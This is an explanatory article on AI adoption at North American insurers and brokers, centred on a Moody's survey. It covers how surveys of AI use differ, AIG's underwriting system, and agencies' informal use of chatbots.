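# AI use at North American insurers and brokers, and why its returns are rarely tracked

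## What did Moody's find, and what kind of survey was it?

A Moody's survey found that two-thirds of North American insurers and insurance brokers have artificial intelligence (AI) in production across their core operations, and that most do not consistently track the returns. Moody's is an American company that rates borrowers' credit and also sells data and software. Recamara (2026), in *AI now mainstream at North American insurers*, reported these two main findings on 18 October for the trade news site Insurance Business. A system is "in production" when people use it in daily work, rather than in a pilot, which is a limited trial before general use. The AI ranges from predictive models, which estimate a quantity such as the expected cost of a claim, to generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little direction at each step.

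If a company doesn't track the results of its AI spending, then the company, its shareholders and the analysts who judge its finances all have trouble telling good purchases from bad ones. The sums at stake may not be large yet. Moody's credit analysts thought in August 2026 that AI's financial benefits to insurers were still modest, as Mixides reported in *AI expected to deliver gradual benefits and new risks* (2026).

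### How insurers and brokers earn money

An insurer, or carrier, takes on a risk in return for a premium and pays the claims. It earns money by keeping whatever remains of the premiums after claims and costs, and by investing the premiums until the claims fall due, which may take a few weeks for a burst pipe but can take years for an injury lawsuit. Property and casualty insurance covers damage to things and liability to others, and includes home, motor and business insurance. Life insurers mostly pay out on a death or provide savings and pensions. In either business, underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms.

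A broker finds and arranges cover for clients but does not carry the risk itself. It usually earns a commission, which is a percentage of the premium. On a $20,000 business policy with a 12% commission, the broker earns $2,400 and keeps it even if the client's warehouse later burns down. When insurance prices fall, the broker earns less commission from the same clients. Mixides (2026) reports in *AI and tech investment to drive next phase of growth* that Moody's analysts expected brokers to grow more slowly, partly for this reason, and thought those with good data and technology would cope best.

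Managing general agents (MGAs) do some of the work of both insurers and brokers. An insurer authorises an MGA to price and accept risks on its behalf, and the MGA earns a commission, often with a share of the profit if claims stay low. The insurer still pays the claims. The published summary of Moody's survey mentions only insurers and brokers, so MGAs may not have been included.

Three ratios show how well an insurer's underwriting is going:

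- The loss ratio is claims, plus the cost of handling them, divided by the premiums earned.
- The expense ratio is the other costs of running the business, such as commissions and salaries, divided by premiums.
- The combined ratio is the sum of the two. Below 100%, the insurer makes a profit on underwriting, before any income from investments.

An insurer that earns $100 million in premiums in a year might spend $68 million on claims and their handling, and $29 million on everything else. Its loss ratio would be 68%, its expense ratio 29% and its combined ratio 97%, leaving an underwriting profit of $3 million. If AI took over enough paperwork to lower the expense ratio by one point, after the cost of the AI itself, profit would rise by a third, to $4 million. Such thin margins are one reason insurers are interested in small savings.

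AI cut the operating expense ratio of the Chinese insurer Ping An by a similar amount, about one percentage point, according to *Motor insurers take lead on AI, study shows*, an article on an earlier Moody's survey. Ping An uses AI throughout its motor business, from advice before the sale to the settlement of claims. The article does not explain how anyone separated the effect of AI from other changes in Ping An's costs. The separation matters because other changes can outweigh the saving from AI. If a bad storm season added five points to the loss ratio of the American insurer in the example, its combined ratio would rise to 101% and it would lose money on underwriting, even with the saving from AI.

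Brokers pay no claims, so they have no combined ratio. A broker would look for a return on AI in its revenue, its staff costs and the number of clients each employee can serve. Moody's single figure for insurers and brokers therefore combines companies that would use different measures of return.

### What the respondents may have meant

The summary published with Recamara's article doesn't include the sample size, the split between insurers and brokers, the survey dates, who answered, or how the questions were worded. Its only figures are "two-thirds" and "most". The missing wording is a serious gap because nearly every term in the two findings can be read loosely or strictly.

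"AI" is the least precise of them. Insurers used statistical models to set prices long before chatbots existed, and many of those models now use machine learning. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in a survey by the broker and consultancy WTW, every private car insurer and nearly every home insurer already used advanced pricing analytics. A car insurer that counts its pricing model as AI could say it has had AI in production for years, while another with the same model could answer no because its managers take "AI" to mean large language models.

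Companies can also interpret "in production" broadly. The term covers both a tool that summarises claim files for a team of ten and a system that prices every policy the company sells. Surveys with looser wording are even less informative. The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that 65% had implemented generative AI, but most of the applications were still proofs of concept, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). "Implemented" clearly included trials. Moody's phrase, "in production", should exclude them, provided that respondents read it as a specialist would.

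Brokers' answers are also complicated by the fact that employees often start using AI before their employer does. In *Agents are using AI. Their agencies mostly aren't*, Sellers (2026) reports that most independent agents in the United States now use AI at work, but few of their agencies have formally adopted it. Independent agents sell policies from several insurers and do much the same work as small brokers. If half of a brokerage's staff write their emails with a chatbot the firm never bought, two managers could honestly give different answers about whether the firm has AI in production.

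"Core operations" would normally mean underwriting, pricing, claims and customer service at an insurer, and finding clients, placing their cover and looking after their policies at a broker. Much of the AI in use is outside those activities or at their edge. In EIOPA's survey, 64% of the uses were internal, including coding assistants, data extraction and help with decisions. An insurer whose programmers write software with AI might or might not count that as using AI in core operations.

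The word "across" is also ambiguous, since it could mean AI in several core operations or in at least one. A result from Verisk, a company that sells data and software to insurers, gives a weak hint about which. Verisk's *Carriers adapt strategically as AI transforms insurance underwriting* reports that 70% of respondents to its survey with Reuters Insights had moved AI into full production for underwriting, which is a core operation. If Moody's respondents took "across" to mean at least one operation, Moody's figure should be at least as high as Verisk's, but it is three or four points lower. They may have taken it to mean several operations, but with a gap that small, it is just as likely that the two samples differ.

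The second finding depends on what "consistently track returns" means. Return on investment (ROI) is benefit minus cost, divided by cost, over a stated period. A system that costs $400,000 a year and saves $500,000 has an annual return of 25%. Many companies use less exact measures. PropertyCasualty360's *Having the AI ROI conversation amid the hype* (2026), an opinion article on AI in underwriting, recommends measuring success by turnaround time, hit ratio (the share of quotes that become policies), loss performance, broker satisfaction and underwriter capacity. An insurer could monitor all five every month without converting them to dollars, and it is unclear whether it would then say that it tracks returns.

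"Consistently" makes the standard stricter still, and it could refer to time or to coverage. One insurer may calculate a return when it asks the board for funding and never update the figure. Another may track the return on its claims system every quarter but ignore its nine other systems. Neither tracks returns consistently. The word also helps to reconcile Moody's finding with a more positive one from the insurance broker Gallagher, which surveyed businesses in general. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in a separate article that 63% of organisations in Gallagher's survey were "actively measuring ROI". A company that measured one project last year can truthfully say that it measures ROI and also that it does not track it consistently.

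The closest match to Moody's result comes from the research firm Datos Insights, which surveyed North American property and casualty insurers in early 2026. Its *AI Implementations in Insurance 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than a quarter of carriers could measure the returns on their AI. Moody's figure covers whether firms track returns, not whether they can. The phrase "few can prove the payoff" in the headline of Recamara's article conflates the two. An insurer that does not track its returns might be able to prove them if it tried, and one that tracks them carefully might find no payoff.

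It is also not entirely clear whom "most" refers to. Suppose 67 of 100 respondents have AI in production. If "most" means most of those 67, at least 34 companies are running AI without consistently tracking its returns. If it means most of the 100, the companies that don't track returns may include the 33 with no AI in production, which have little to track. The statement would then be true even if only 18 of the 67 users failed to track returns consistently, and the other 49, nearly three-quarters of them, could be tracking theirs carefully. The first reading is more natural, and the result from Datos Insights supports it, but only the questionnaire could show which is correct.

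### Which Moody's ran it

Moody's Corporation has two businesses, which it describes as separate divisions. Moody's Ratings publishes credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a company or government is to pay what it owes. Many insurers have such ratings, and clients and brokers consult them before relying on an insurer to pay a claim that may arise years later. The other business, which goes by the name Moody's and appears in the accounts as Moody's Analytics, sells data, research and software. Moody's (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $4.1 billion from ratings and $3.6 billion from analytics.

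They earn that money in different ways, so they have different interests in a survey about AI. The ratings business earns its money mainly from fees for assigning and monitoring ratings, according to Moody's *Segment Information*. The analytics business has insurers and brokers among its customers, and offers them models of hurricanes and other catastrophes, a database of more than 450 million companies and other entities, and software that helps underwriters process more applications. Some of its products are AI. The *Quarterly report* (2026) lists the group's January 2025 purchase of CAPE Analytics, which uses AI to assess the risk of damage to buildings.

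The North American survey very probably came from the ratings business. Insurance Business filed the article under the keyword "Moody's Ratings", and Moody's Ratings had run a similar survey of Asian insurers a year earlier. The name "Moody's" in a headline would not be enough to show this, because the other business pays for surveys too. It commissioned the magazine Asian Banking & Finance to question 50 senior and mid-level bank executives between August and December 2025 for *The APAC Lending Paradox*, a study of bank lending in the Asia-Pacific region. The two businesses also appear together in public. The programme for Moody's 2026 webinar *Insurance Unlocked* puts the rating analysts' view of AI and insurance alongside a presentation of Moody's own AI capabilities.

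As a seller of AI, Moody's gains from a high adoption figure, because companies don't want to be the last to buy. It gains less from the finding that most buyers don't consistently track their returns. The respondents' own motives may matter more. If they were companies that Moody's rates, they had a reason to appear modern and well run. That would tend to raise both the share reporting AI in production and the share reporting that they track returns. Most respondents still admitted that they don't track returns consistently, so on that assumption this finding is more reliable than the adoption figure.

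The respondents' rank could also affect the figures. BlackRock, the asset manager, surveyed 463 insurance executives and found that top executives saw more AI progress than the level below them, by a gap of 22 points, according to Insurance Business' *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (2026). BlackRock asked a different question from Moody's, so the gap can't be applied directly to Moody's results. Still, if chief executives answered Moody's survey and their deputies would have answered 22 points lower, the deputies' figure would be about 45% instead of two-thirds.

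### Moody's other surveys of insurers

Moody's Ratings has surveyed insurers about AI before, on a small scale. In October 2025 it published answers from 12 life insurers and nine property and casualty insurers in China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Asia Insurance Review's *APAC insurers are using AI extensively despite technological challenges* (2025). Seventeen of the 21 (81%) said AI had made them more efficient or productive, and 12 (57%) said it had improved their customers' experience. With so few respondents, one changed answer moves a result by almost five percentage points.

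Other Moody's surveys of the industry have been slightly larger. *Economic uncertainty dominates while capital positioning remains strong* (Mixides, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of the chief financial officers of 27 European insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). *Insurers and asset managers strengthen cybersecurity oversight and expand budgets* (Mixides, 2025) reports a cybersecurity survey of 102 respondents, some of them asset managers.

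If the North American survey falls somewhere in that range, its headline number is less reliable than it looks. Suppose Moody's had picked 21 companies at random and 14 of them, two-thirds, had AI in production. The 95% confidence interval for the share among all companies would run from about 45% to 83%. With 68 out of 102, it would run from about 57% to 75%. These intervals don't account for the fact that companies choose whether to answer, and those keen on AI may be more likely to do so. It is fair to conclude from the first finding that a majority of companies probably have AI in production, but the estimate is too imprecise for a five-point difference from another survey to mean much.

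News coverage of the Asian survey also omitted details and gave differing figures. According to *Motor insurers take lead on AI, study shows*, more than 80% of respondents reported gains in efficiency and customer experience, but Asia Insurance Review gives 57% for customer experience. *Motor insurers take lead on AI, study shows* also reports that nearly 75% of insurers use AI for motor insurance, without giving the number of companies behind the percentage. That figure cannot be based on the nine property and casualty insurers, because six out of nine is 67% and seven is 78%.

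Neither article mentions whether the Asian insurers had measured the gains they reported. An insurer can believe AI has made it more efficient because its managers see claims moving faster, even if it has no record of how fast claims moved before. The 81% who saw gains in Asia and the majority who do not consistently track returns in North America could therefore be similar companies answering different questions.

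Moody's asked the Asian insurers where they use AI. The most common use was in marketing, sales and distribution, and more than 60% used it in customer service and in claims. Fewer used it in product development and underwriting, where Moody's thought the work still needed the judgment of experienced actuaries, who calculate what a risk is likely to cost.

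## What does AI do inside an insurer or a brokerage?

Insurers use AI mainly to estimate numbers, such as the likely cost of a claim, and to read and write documents. Brokers use it mostly for documents. A few insurers have begun to link tasks, so that software takes an application through several steps before an employee looks at it.

### Predictive, generative and agentic AI

A predictive model takes facts about a risk or a claim and returns a number. Actuaries build one from records of past policies, adjusting it until its estimates come close to what the insurer paid. A property model might take a building's age, construction and location and return the chance of a fire in the coming year and the likely cost of one. The same facts always produce the same number, and the insurer can compare the model's estimates with the claims that follow.

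Insurers use generative AI to summarise files, draft letters and write computer code. A large language model takes in text, and often images, and produces new text one likely word after another, so it can process a broker's letter that follows no fixed layout, which a pricing model can't. But the output can read well and still contain a wrong figure, so someone has to check it against the original.

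Agentic AI runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a search of the policy database or the insurer's own pricing model. Its output names a tool, and ordinary software runs that tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or an employee has to approve something. An agentic system can, for example, get a price from a predictive model and then draft the quote letter. A mistake at an early step passes into all the later ones.

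An insurer that says it uses AI could mean any of these, and the share that can say so depends heavily on which use a survey asks about. Of the 59 North American insurers in WTW's survey, nearly 80% used advanced pricing models and more than half used generative AI, but only 16% used AI to augment underwriting, according to *Insurers See Gains from Advanced Analytics and AI Use* (2026).

A report on a 2026 survey by the research firm Celent, published by the software company Hyland, describes large insurers with detailed plans for agentic AI and many smaller ones trying out Microsoft's Copilot or a similar assistant. Krantz of Datos Insights found that in early 2026 the most common live uses among North American property and casualty insurers all involved reading and summarising documents, and that agentic AI had only just reached production. So unless survey evidence shows otherwise, an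 insurer's newest AI system is more likely to read documents than to run a process by itself.

### One policy, from application to claim

Suppose a furniture maker with a workshop and a warehouse asks its broker for business insurance. The broker sends several insurers a submission, a bundle of documents that might include a covering letter, an application form, a list of the buildings and their values, and claims records from previous insurers. Most commercial insurance in the United States starts this way. Insurance Journal reported that independent agents wrote 87.7% of commercial premiums in 2025.

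At the insurer, a language model reads the bundle and fills in a standard record with the addresses, values, number of employees and past losses. An underwriter or an assistant used to type this in. Nobody has decided anything yet, but every later step uses this record, so an employee should check at least the most important figures.

The next step is to compare the record with the insurer's appetite, meaning the kinds of business it wants. Some of this needs no AI, since a fixed rule can reject any business in a state where the insurer has no licence. A language model is more useful where the guidelines are written in prose and the facts are scattered, for example where the insurer accepts woodworking shops only if they store varnish safely. Each application gets a score or a place in a queue, and the underwriter chooses which ones to quote. But a low ranking can amount to a rejection, because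 a busy underwriter may never reach the bottom of the queue.

Insurers use predictive models mainly for pricing. Suppose an insurer's models estimate that a customer has a 0.4% chance each year of a serious fire, with an average cost of $2 million. They also estimate a 3% chance of water damage costing $60,000 and a 4% chance of a liability claim costing $95,000. Multiplying each chance by its cost gives $8,000, $1,800 and $3,800, so the insurer expects to pay $13,600 a year in claims. If it wants claims to take 68% of the premium, leaving 29% for other costs and 3% for profit, it needs to charge $13,600 divided by 0.68, or $20,000.

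If the language model dropped a zero when it read the value of the buildings, the expected cost of a fire would fall to $200,000. Expected claims would come to $6,400 and the premium to about $9,400, less than half of what it should be, even though the pricing model had worked correctly.

The underwriter decides whether to charge the model's price. They might lower it for a new sprinkler system that the model has no field for, or raise it after a worrying inspection. This judgment matters more in unusual lines of business. According to Insurance Journal, WTW's survey found that specialised insurers were much slower than car and home insurers to adopt advanced analytics. This is probably partly because they have fewer similar policies to build a model from.

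Once the client accepts the quote, the insurer produces the policy. Ordinary software can assemble most of the document from the agreed terms and a library of standard clauses. Generative AI can draft the covering letter or an unusual clause, and compare the finished policy with the quote. The underwriter or a specialist in policy wording should approve anything non-standard, because the insurer may have to pay claims based on the policy's wording even if it intended something different.

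Eight months later a sprinkler pipe bursts in the warehouse and ruins $60,000 of stock. The furniture maker reports the loss by phone and sends photographs and invoices. A language model can turn these into a claim record with the date, cause and items damaged. It can also pick out the policy clauses that seem relevant. The adjuster, the employee who handles the claim, decides whether the policy covers the loss.

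A severity model then estimates the claim's final cost by statistically comparing the facts in the record with past claims. The insurer uses the estimate to set a reserve, which is money set aside for a claim it has not yet paid, and to send expensive cases to experienced adjusters. In WTW's survey, 29% of insurers used advanced analytics this way and 33% used them to detect fraud. Claims departments use advanced analytics much less than pricing departments do, even though both work with numbers that predictive models handle well.

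A fraud model scores a claim on factors such as its timing, the claimant's history and whether an invoice has turned up before. A high score is a reason to investigate but proves very little. If 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones, it flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. About three-quarters of the flagged claims are honest, so an investigator has to review them all before the insurer refuses to pay any.

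Settlement combines the coverage decision, the cost estimate and the result of any fraud check. For small, simple claims, some insurers let software do all of this and pay the claim, which the industry calls straight-through processing. In WTW's survey, 14% of insurers did this and another 36% planned to. The furniture maker's $60,000 claim would probably be too large for that, so an adjuster would approve the payment.

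### Which functions have live systems, and who approves the work

Few insurers use AI at every one of these steps. The credit rating agency AM Best surveyed about 150 insurers and managing general agents in November 2025 and found live use most evident in IT and programming, administration, underwriting and claims, Insurance Journal reported. Moody's analysts wrote in August 2026 that insurers were introducing AI into selected areas of their operations, according to Mixides.

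Programming and administration come first on AM Best's list, though neither is a step in handling the furniture maker's policy. A programmer at an insurer might ask a language model for code that moves data from an old claims system to a new one, then review and test it. An administrator might use a model to enter data or sort documents. Mistakes in this work are easier to catch before they reach a customer, which may be why cautious companies start there.

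In AM Best's survey, 68% of insurers said some of their AI came from third-party products. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI isn't replacing agents, but it's changing their value* (2026), the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates US state regulators, notes that insurers are still responsible for decisions that AI supports.

Most insurers keep an employee in charge of important decisions. AM Best's analysis suggests that simple risks may go through automatically or with a light review, which leaves underwriters more time for complex ones. Verisk found insurers choosing limited automation that keeps human judgment in the process. Verisk sells an AI assistant for underwriters, so it has a reason to describe the market this way, but AM Best's account is similar.

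An underwriter's approval is a better check when the underwriter reads the original submission as well as the AI summary. If the summary leaves out a fire three years ago, an underwriter who reads nothing else can't notice the omission and will approve the application. The signature doesn't show which documents the underwriter read.

### How AIG's system reads submissions

American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about 22,100 employees, has published a good deal about how its main underwriting system works. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at AIG* draws on the company's investor presentations and earnings calls to describe it. AIG struggled with the volume of paper. Reviewing one complex commercial submission by hand could take three to four weeks. Lexington, the AIG unit that insures risks ordinary insurers avoid, received about 300,000 new-business submissions in 2024 and sold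 about 6,700 policies, or about one for every 45 submissions.

AIG Assist first uses a component named Auto Extract, in which large language models pull data from documents in many formats. It then compares each submission with the relevant business unit's risk appetite, ranks it and writes a summary. Underwriters used to start with an unsorted set of documents and work through submissions in order of arrival. With AIG Assist, they start with a ranked list that includes the data and a summary for each submission. They still decide which risks to take, at what price and on what terms.

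Peter Zaffino, then AIG's chief executive, said the accuracy of data extraction had risen from about 75% to more than 90%. If that means the share of fields read correctly, a submission with 50 fields would still contain about five mistakes at 90%. Some would be harmless, such as a misspelt street name, but others could be as serious as the missing zero in the furniture maker's price.

AIG first introduced the system in financial lines, which include cover for the directors of companies and charities, and then in parts of Lexington. By February 2026 it had extended the system to seven more lines of business and planned to introduce it more widely in North America, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *AIG’s GenAI Deployment Sees Outcomes ‘Beyond Expectations’* (2026). AIG has also piloted a similar document reader in claims,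 meant to shorten the time between the report of a loss and the letter setting out AIG's position on cover.

AIG Assist mostly follows a fixed sequence of steps. AIG is now working on a successor made up of several AI agents with Palantir, a data software company, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. One agent would extract data from the submission, another would assess the risk against AIG's guidelines, and another would compare the price with the company's targets. A further agent would combine their findings for the underwriter, according to *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* (Musselwhite, 2026), which reported on an earnings call. Software called an orchestration layer would manage the handovers between agents. Zaffino said human oversight would remain essential and that staff would be able to watch each agent and step in. In May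 2026 the new system was still in beta testing.

To give the agents a reliable picture of the business, AIG uses Palantir's Foundry software to build an "ontology", a digital map of how its policies, data and underwriting processes relate to one another. It has already used this method on whole portfolios. In October 2025 AIG agreed to buy the right to offer renewals to customers of Everest, another insurer, on policies worth about $2 billion in premiums. It built an ontology of Everest's portfolio so that its underwriters could study the prices, the limits and the size of loss at which each policy starts to pay. People made the decisions there too. AIG says that having several agents evaluate a portfolio by themselves is a longer-term aim.

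Nearly all of this comes from AIG, and much of it from Zaffino. In September 2026 AIG announced that he would leave its board for Palantir (Hemenway, 2026, *AIG Executive Chair and Former CEO Zaffino Set to Exit for Palantir*). His closeness to Palantir, the system's supplier, is a reason for caution about how well the system performs, but less of a reason to doubt the steps, which AIG has described consistently to its investors.

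In the first half of 2026, AIG had AI in production in underwriting, in a pilot in claims and in beta testing for its agents. A single survey answer about a company's AI use can miss these differences.

### What brokers and agents use AI for

The documents that AIG Assist reads come from brokers and agents, who have begun to use AI to prepare them. When a client emails an updated form, someone at the agency usually opens it and types the new details into the agency's management system, its database of clients and policies. AI can extract the details and put them in a standard format, as Coverager's *AI Use Cases Independent Agencies Can Put to Work Now* explains. The agency can then reuse the data in a submission. If the insurer has a system like AIG's, its AI may then extract the same data from a document that the agency's AI prepared.

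A language model can also help brokers compare quotes. If three insurers send the furniture maker's broker quotes with different wording, the model can put their prices, limits, deductibles (the part of a loss that the client pays) and exclusions in one table. Suppose the cheapest policy excludes water damage from sprinklers, but the table omits this. If the broker recommends that policy and a sprinkler pipe bursts, the furniture maker will have no cover for the damage and may sue the broker for bad advice. The broker therefore has to check the wording before recommending a policy, and the client makes the final choice.

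Brokers do a similar task after the sale, when they check that the policy the insurer issued matches the quote. *Independent Agents Are Past AI Hype* (Connors, 2026) lists this check among the repetitive jobs where agencies get results from AI, along with summarising calls, processing email and drafting messages to clients. Connors runs the technology council of the Big "I", the trade association of American independent agents, and warns that too many half-personal, AI-written messages can damage a relationship faster than silence.

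Many agents are also wary of letting AI deal with clients directly. About 26% would not consider it even for taking a new customer's contact details, according to IA Magazine's *Agents Using AI Save 4 Hours a Week, Says Liberty Mutual Study*. The insurer's study found that the most common uses in agencies were writing marketing material (18%) and summarising meetings (17%), neither of which is specific to insurance, followed by comparing policy details (13%).

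Verisk's survey found more advanced use of AI than Liberty Mutual's study did, with brokers and reinsurers relying on it more heavily than other companies. Verisk suggests that AI helps brokers because they compare policies from different insurers. Firm size could explain part of the difference between the two studies, since a global broker can afford systems that a family agency can't. Larger agencies in Liberty Mutual's study were also more likely to have adopted an AI tool.

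### Why agents use AI more than their agencies do

*Insights from the 2026 Independent Agency Growth Study* (Liberty Mutual, 2026) reports on a December 2025 survey of 1,149 owners and employees of independent agencies. It found that 65% had used AI for work in the past year, including some who used it only a few times, and 41% used it every week. Only 14% said their agency had implemented an AI tool.

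Other surveys give much higher figures for agencies. *Independent agency revenue rose at three in four firms* (Recamara, 2026) cites a Big "I" study that put AI use among independent agencies at 46%, up from 15% two years earlier. A separate survey by the association's technology council, described in the Big "I"'s *Two-Thirds of Independent Agents Plan to Increase AI Use This Year* (2026), found 33% of agencies "just experimenting", 22% using AI in limited areas and 8% using it in daily workflows, for a total of 63%. The spread from 14% to 63% probably depends on whether respondents counted employees who use a chatbot on their own.

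The difference in effort explains much of the gap. An agent needs only a browser and a few minutes to get help with an email, but an agency that wants AI in its daily work has to choose a product, connect it to its other systems, write rules and train its staff. In the technology council's survey, 45% of agencies used ChatGPT or another public language model, but only 13% had tools for extracting data from documents. Those tools are most useful when they connect to the agency's database.

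Those connections are hard to make. Insurance Business' *Experimenting or executing?* notes that agencies, insurers and technology suppliers all run different systems. An agent who sells for ten insurers may have to log in to ten websites. Connors argues that agencies already buy enough technology but don't integrate it, and that staff forget any tool outside their normal workflow. The obstacles that the technology council described to Carrier Management (2026) include small budgets, confusion about suppliers, and the fact that many agencies have never written down how they do their work. Policy renewals are hard to automate if each employee handles them differently.

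Owners also have more to lose than their employees, so it is reasonable for those who doubt AI or don't understand it to wait before adopting it. If a chatbot leaks a client's medical details or invents an exclusion, the client will probably sue the agency. In the council's survey, the top concerns were privacy and compliance (24%) and inaccurate output (22%), and cost came near the bottom. Liberty Mutual found that only 29% of agency owners thought they knew enough about AI to make business decisions about it, and only 22% of agents trusted it with business data and client information.

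But some staff use AI while their firms wait. The design consultancy Cake & Arrow interviewed 16 agents and brokers in 13 states, and some said they worked through personal ChatGPT accounts that their employers couldn't see, according to Risk & Insurance's *Insurance Agents Are Using AI Faster Than Their Firms Can Govern It* (2026). One account manager didn't know whether this was allowed or how to manage so many clients without it, and so was "not asking a lot of questions". Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, and Cake & Arrow may have a commercial interest because it designs software. But only 18% of the agents in Liberty Mutual's much larger study said their agency had a well-defined policy on AI, so many others could be in the same position.

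Training is also informal. Agency staff most often learn new technology from one another, and nearly 23% of respondents to the technology council's survey said they had no consistent training process, according to IA Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Independent Agents Plan to Increase AI Use This Year*. Learning this way can spread good habits, but also bad ones such as pasting a client's whole file into a public chatbot, and the owner may not hear about either. An agency whose staff use AI privately has no invoices or usage records for it, so it would struggle to calculate a return.

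## How many insurers have AI in everyday use?

Most North American insurers probably use at least one AI system daily, but far fewer use AI in most of their work. Survey estimates of the share using AI range from 41% to 73%, largely because the sponsors asked different people different questions.

AM Best's survey is the closest in design to Moody's, since both companies rate insurers' credit. AM Best surveyed insurers it rates and managing general agents whose performance it assesses. Of these, 41% said they were actively using AI across core business areas, compared with two-thirds in Moody's survey. Nearly 20% of AM Best's respondents said they were at an advanced stage.

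Verisk's much higher figure of 70% for underwriting comes from 130 insurance professionals, according to Reuters Events' *Moving Beyond the Pilot*. But *World Property and Casualty Insurance Report 2026* (2026), by the French consulting and technology company Capgemini, reports that 60% of property and casualty insurers are exploring AI or testing it in proofs of concept. Celent found that 66% of North American insurers had adopted generative AI, but thinks most are still in the initial phases. BlackRock's *Different by Design* (2026) reports how many respondents had at least one "scaled" use of AI, presumably meaning one that has grown beyond a trial.

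| Sponsor | Date | Sample | What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, reported by Recamara | Published October 2026 | North American insurers and brokers, number not stated | AI in production across core operations | Two-thirds |
| AM Best | November 2025 | 152 insurers and managing general agents | Active use of AI across core business areas; advanced stage of implementation | 41%; nearly 20% |
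| Verisk with Reuters | Not stated, probably late 2025 | 130 insurance professionals, including brokers and reinsurers | AI in full production for underwriting | 70% |
| Capgemini | December 2025 to March 2026 | 344 senior executives of property and casualty insurers in 18 markets | Stage of AI adoption | 60% exploring or testing |
| Celent | Published June 2026 | North American insurers, number not stated | Adoption of generative AI | 66%, with most insurers in "initial phases" |
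| BlackRock | August 2026 | 463 insurance investment professionals in 31 countries | At least one scaled use of AI | 73% of top executives, 51% of others |
| Datos Insights | Early 2026 | 42 senior technology leaders at US insurers | AI in production; agentic AI running | Most; 17% |

### Could chance explain the gap?

A survey of some companies only gives an estimate of the share among all of them. If the sponsor picks the companies at random, the margin of error is about

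1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who answer yes and n is the number of respondents. If the sponsor repeated the survey many times, the result would fall within this margin of the true share about 95 times in 100.

For AM Best, p is 0.41 and n is 152, so the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 152), or about 8 points either way. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 49%. Verisk's 70% has a similar margin.

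The margin of error for Moody's survey depends on its sample size, which is unknown. For a result of two-thirds, it would be about 17 points with 30 respondents and 7.5 points with 150. Moody's figure and AM Best's differ by 26 points. Even if Moody's had 30 respondents, the margin of error on that difference would be about 19 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The time between the two surveys could explain more of the difference. AM Best ran its survey in November 2025, and Moody's published its findings 11 months later. In Celent's yearly surveys, the share of insurers using generative AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 28% in 2024, 44% in 2025 and 66% in 2026, a gain of 22 points in the last year. If Moody's ran its survey in August 2026 and use in core operations had grown at that same pace, AM Best's 41% would have risen to about 57% by then. The remaining 10-point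 difference could easily be due to chance.

Celent's figures may exaggerate the pace, though. They also show the share of insurers with AI governance rising from 28% to 81% in one year. Insurers may have moved that fast, but part of the increase could come from changes in who answered the survey or how its questions were worded.

All these margins assume random samples, but companies choose whether to answer, so none of these samples is random. Suppose 400 of 1,000 insurers use AI in their core operations. If 20% of the users answer a survey and only 10% of the others do, there will be 80 replies from users and 60 from non-users, and the survey will show 57% using AI when the true share is 40%. A larger sample would have the same bias. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula suggests, and nobody can calculate by how much without knowing who declined to answer.

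### One live tool or many

If five insurers each have one live AI tool, each in a different department, all five would answer yes to a survey question about having at least one tool. Only one would answer yes to a question about AI in claims, and perhaps none to a question about AI across the business.

BlackRock's measure is the easiest to satisfy, since one scaled use is enough. Questions about a specific task produce much lower figures. Earnix, which sells pricing software to insurers, surveyed 400 insurance executives worldwide and found that 23% of insurers used AI to process claims and 18% to issue policies. A question about results is stricter still. According to *The AI-First Property and Casualty Insurer* by BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI projects, 38% of property and casualty insurers generate value at scale from AI in core workflows.

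AM Best's results show how loosely respondents can read a question. Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (2026) reports that live use was highest in IT and programming, at 38%, followed by administration, at 27%. Live use in underwriting was therefore at most 27%. But 41% of respondents said they were actively using AI across core business areas, so at least a third of those companies had no live AI in underwriting. Some may have had it in claims instead, and others may have counted pilots as active use.

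The surveys differ most on underwriting. In Verisk's survey, 70% of respondents reported AI in full production, but AM Best's figure can't exceed 27%, and WTW's, for AI that augments underwriting, was 16%. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap. WTW's respondents may have taken "augment underwriting" to mean helping with the decision, while Verisk's could have counted a tool that only reads applications. Verisk's respondents also included brokers and reinsurers, who were the heaviest users of AI in the survey. And because Verisk surveyed individual professionals, several of the 130 could work for the same company. Its figure is probably the least typical of the three.

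### Which companies and which people answered

Large insurers are well ahead of smaller ones. Simmons and Barnes-Cook (2026) surveyed the chief information officers of 44 property and casualty insurers for Datos Insights and found that 74% of large insurers and 24% of midsize ones were piloting agentic AI. If the survey covered similar numbers of large and midsize insurers, each figure could be off by nearly 20 points, but a 50-point gap is too wide to be due to chance.

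A survey's result therefore depends on its mix of companies. AM Best's sample leaves out insurers that it doesn't rate, and Capgemini interviewed executives at what it calls leading insurers. Readers can't learn much from either sample about small local insurers.

If large insurers are more likely to use AI, the share of insurers using it can also understate how likely a customer is to deal with one that does. Suppose a market has 100 insurers, and the 20 largest collect 80% of the premiums. If all 20 use AI and a quarter of the other 80 do, then 40% of the insurers use AI. But if the smaller insurers are all the same size, the insurers using AI collect 85% of the premiums.

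Many insurers that use AI spend little on it. In a summary of an industry forum, Datos Insights (2026) reports that 70% of insurers spent less than $500,000 on AI in the past year. That could pay for writing assistants and perhaps a document reader, but probably not for a system like AIG's. An insurer that spends this little can still truthfully report that it has AI in production.

Survey results also depend on who answers. BlackRock's 22-point gap between top executives and other respondents is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points even if only 100 of the 463 respondents were top executives. But the two groups may work at different companies, so the gap doesn't show that executives and managers in the same company disagree.

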